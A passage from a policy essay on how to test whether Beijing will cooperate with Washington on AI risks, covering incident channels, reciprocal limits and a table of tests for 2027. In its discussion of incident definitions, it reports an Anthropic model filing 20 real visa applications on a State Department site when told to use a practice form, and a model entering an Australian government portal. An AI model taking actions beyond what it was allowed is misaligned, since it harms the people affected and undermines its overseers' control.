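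A harder test would require the United States to make an offer. It could propose that each government forbid its companies to release the weights of models that cross an agreed threshold for biological weapons, and that each let the other's experts repeat the tests. Or it could start with ideas that already have some Chinese support. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue that helps inform official talks. The experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include a red line around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks.

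If Beijing rejected such an offer, left it unanswered for six months or demanded chips in return, that would be real evidence against the strongest version of the thesis. Asking the US to accept the same limit would not count against it, because a mutual limit binds both countries. A demand for concessions is plausible, since Elmgren and Koh write that China has sought them for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms.

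### Evidence that should count for little

China could end 2027 without a general AI law and still be a good partner. The CAC can bind developers through its own rules, and a general law might mostly cover content and jobs. The lack of any binding rule on catastrophic risks would be stronger evidence against the claim than the lack of a general law.

Harsh rhetoric is an even worse guide. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, but any Chinese government would have objected to the essay's call for tighter chip controls. On September 14, the day the foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as fearmongering, Trump posted that the only guardrail the US needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews. Neither statement ruled out cooperation,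 since the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel less than two weeks later.

Views outside government are also milder than official ones. Sheehan and Zhuang found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles responded to calls for a slowdown with more scepticism than rejection, much as Americans did.

Friendly statements are equally weak evidence. *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival was striking, but jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Another speech by Xi about human control of AI should hardly change anyone's view.

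### How each side can explain everything away

Advocates can explain away contrary evidence by blaming Washington for every failure, reading every silence as private concern, and calling every weak institution a first step. Each of these explanations is sometimes true. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and none of the 150 organisations in its programme for fixing software flaws was Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. But an advocate could use those facts to excuse almost any Chinese reluctance to cooperate on AI.

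The excuse about silence is the weakest of the three, because an unconcerned government would be silent too. The excuse about first steps can be tested if whoever calls CnAISDA a first step also says what the second step is and when to expect it.

A one-sided collection of evidence causes the same problem. MIRI compiles statements that show China's desire to coordinate. The list can grow whenever Xi gives a speech supporting coordination, but it doesn't shrink when a promise goes unfulfilled. That is fine for a collection of promising signals, but its length doesn't measure how willing Beijing is to coordinate.

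It is a mistake to become more confident in the thesis after good news without becoming less confident after bad news. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance and thinks a new US–China agreement is as likely as not. If the agreement would raise their confidence to 60%, its absence must lower it to 40%, because the two results must average to the original 50%.

Sceptics can do the same thing in reverse by calling every concession propaganda. They can say that the incident channel requires no sacrifice from China, the safety guidance is meant for foreigners, Zhipu's delay was marketing, and Xi didn't ask for chips because he no longer needs them. Some of these explanations are probably right. But if a sceptic would also have cited a rejected channel, missing guidance or a demand for chips as proof of bad faith, what actually happened is not evidence for the sceptic's view.

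McGuire's theory is at some risk of fitting any outcome. He expects Beijing to refuse an effective agreement as long as it thinks it can catch up. If Beijing refuses, he can say that the American lead is still too small, and if it agrees, he can say that pressure worked. But the theory can be tested, because he thinks tighter controls could bring a lead of 18 to 24 months. If the lead reached 18 months and Beijing still refused even modest limits on both countries, he would be wrong.

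That test is unlikely to happen in 2027. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Until the test happens, sceptics could name a concession they would accept as sincere, such as Beijing blocking a profitable model.

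Some Chinese commentators treat the US in the same way. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who see a plan to contain China both in American calls to slow AI down and in American refusals to do so. If they see both as containment, no American policy could change their minds.

### When should a failure count against Beijing?

Counting a Chinese refusal only when the US had made a specific offer would settle many of these disputes. A specific offer comes from someone who can speak for the US government, states what each side would do, and gives Beijing a reasonable time to answer. It also shouldn't be tied to an unrelated demand that Beijing was bound to reject.

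Bessent's proposal for an incident channel left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced the channel within a week. This counts as a Chinese acceptance, though it required little sacrifice.

Amodei's essay doesn't count as an American offer under the rule, because a company's chief executive can't bind the US and the essay also asked for chip controls. Beijing's angry reply was therefore not a refusal of an American offer. By the same standard, Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from a Chinese think tank was not a refusal by Washington.

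The November session is harder to classify. Bessent had publicly set out an expected agenda, but that isn't an offer, and no public record shows whether American officials made a proposal to their Chinese counterparts or how the Chinese side responded. Neither side should be blamed until more information becomes public.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that fragmented bureaucracies can stop cooperation even when leaders want it, especially in the US, where senior officials change with each administration. Without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise the next step, a leaders' agreement yields "a channel rather than a process". A delay of a few months after an agreement is therefore only weak evidence against the claim.

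Under this rule, the strongest version of the thesis can't be refuted if Washington never makes a specific offer, because Beijing would have nothing to refuse. The thesis should then be described as untested, rather than as having survived a test. MacCarthy and Schonander's preferred dialogue would make it even harder to test, since they want both sides to share methods without negotiating. That may well be the best way to make models safer, but it would reveal very little about whether China would accept limits.

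Nor does the rule excuse inaction at home. Beijing doesn't need an American offer to stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can easily see whether officials met, what they published and which model weights a company released. Incidents are much harder to see, partly because people define them differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents. Elmgren and Koh would use the channel only for a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

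Two American cases show how much the choice of definition matters. In June 2026 a model entered an Australian government portal, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Both are incidents under Wei and Heim's definition if they could have caused harm, but neither clearly meets Elmgren and Koh's. The narrower definition is better for scoring Beijing because it limits the test to events that almost anyone would expect a partner to report.

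Some proposals would also make the channel easier to check. IAPS, the American think tank behind Elmgren and Koh's work, recommends a standard text template for alerts, with examples of when to send one. If the two governments published the template, outsiders could compare known incidents with it. Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to review each incident afterwards, and even a short public summary of a review would show that the channel was in use. At the October event covered by China Daily, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the two sides could begin with incidents already on the public record. Outsiders would then know what the officials ought to be discussing.

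Public databases will help only a little. OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. An AI system wrote the summary and misspelled Bessent's name. More importantly, the monitor can't include incidents that no journalist has reported. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that American forces nearly moved to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of an AI error. This became public because people connected to the US military talked to CNN. A similar leak from the Chinese military is much less likely, so a year without known Chinese incidents would prove little.

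American officials might also fail this test, because they can't warn China about incidents they haven't heard of. According to Hoefer, in October the White House had only just put a defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to the government.

Compliance with mutual limits is the hardest thing to observe. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the necessary data don't exist. IAPS describes export verification methods that could be running within a year, but they are meant to enforce American controls on chips. A chip's location doesn't show what the model running on it can do. For 2027, it is more realistic to test whether Beijing agrees to a limit and some way of checking it than whether it complies.

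### Tests for 2027

Only two of the nine tests, the test message and the draft standard, are certain to produce a result in 2027. The other seven stay open until something else happens, such as a new quarrel, a dangerous release or an American proposal. One bad result shouldn't be enough to reject the whole thesis, but some would be hard to reconcile with it. The strongest evidence against the claim that Beijing is reducing risks at home would be Beijing ignoring a dangerous open release. The strongest evidence against the claim that it will accept limits would be its refusal of a fair reciprocal offer.

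| Test | Deadline | Where to look | Advocates should expect | Sceptics should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks:** an AI session, if Washington proposes dates | June 30 | Chinese ministries, US Treasury | A session with technical officials | No session, or diplomats who complain about chips |
| **Talks:** a new dispute over chips or Taiwan | Six months after it starts | Chinese foreign ministry | Talks continue or soon resume | Talks remain suspended |
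| **Talks:** a test message on the incident channel | June 30 | Both governments | Both confirm it | No confirmation |
| **Talks:** a serious Chinese AI incident abroad, once the channel works | 30 days after it becomes public | US officials, Chinese replies, news reports | Beijing sends a warning | No warning |
| **Home:** open release of a model past a published danger threshold | 90 days after the second evaluation | Evaluators, the CAC | An official response | No response |
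| **Home:** a Chinese model that trains itself without people | December 31 | The developer, the CAC, TC260 | Required tests or conditions | Only general warnings |
| **Home:** a draft standard for testing weapons help or loss of control | September 30 | TC260 | A public draft | Standards on content and ordinary security only |
| **Limits:** military AI in the US–China action plan, if Washington asks | June 30 | The published plan | A sentence on human control | No such sentence, or no plan |
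| **Limits:** a specific US offer of a reciprocal limit | Six months after the offer | The offer and Beijing's reply | Acceptance, or a counter-offer that limits both sides | Refusal, silence or a demand for chips |
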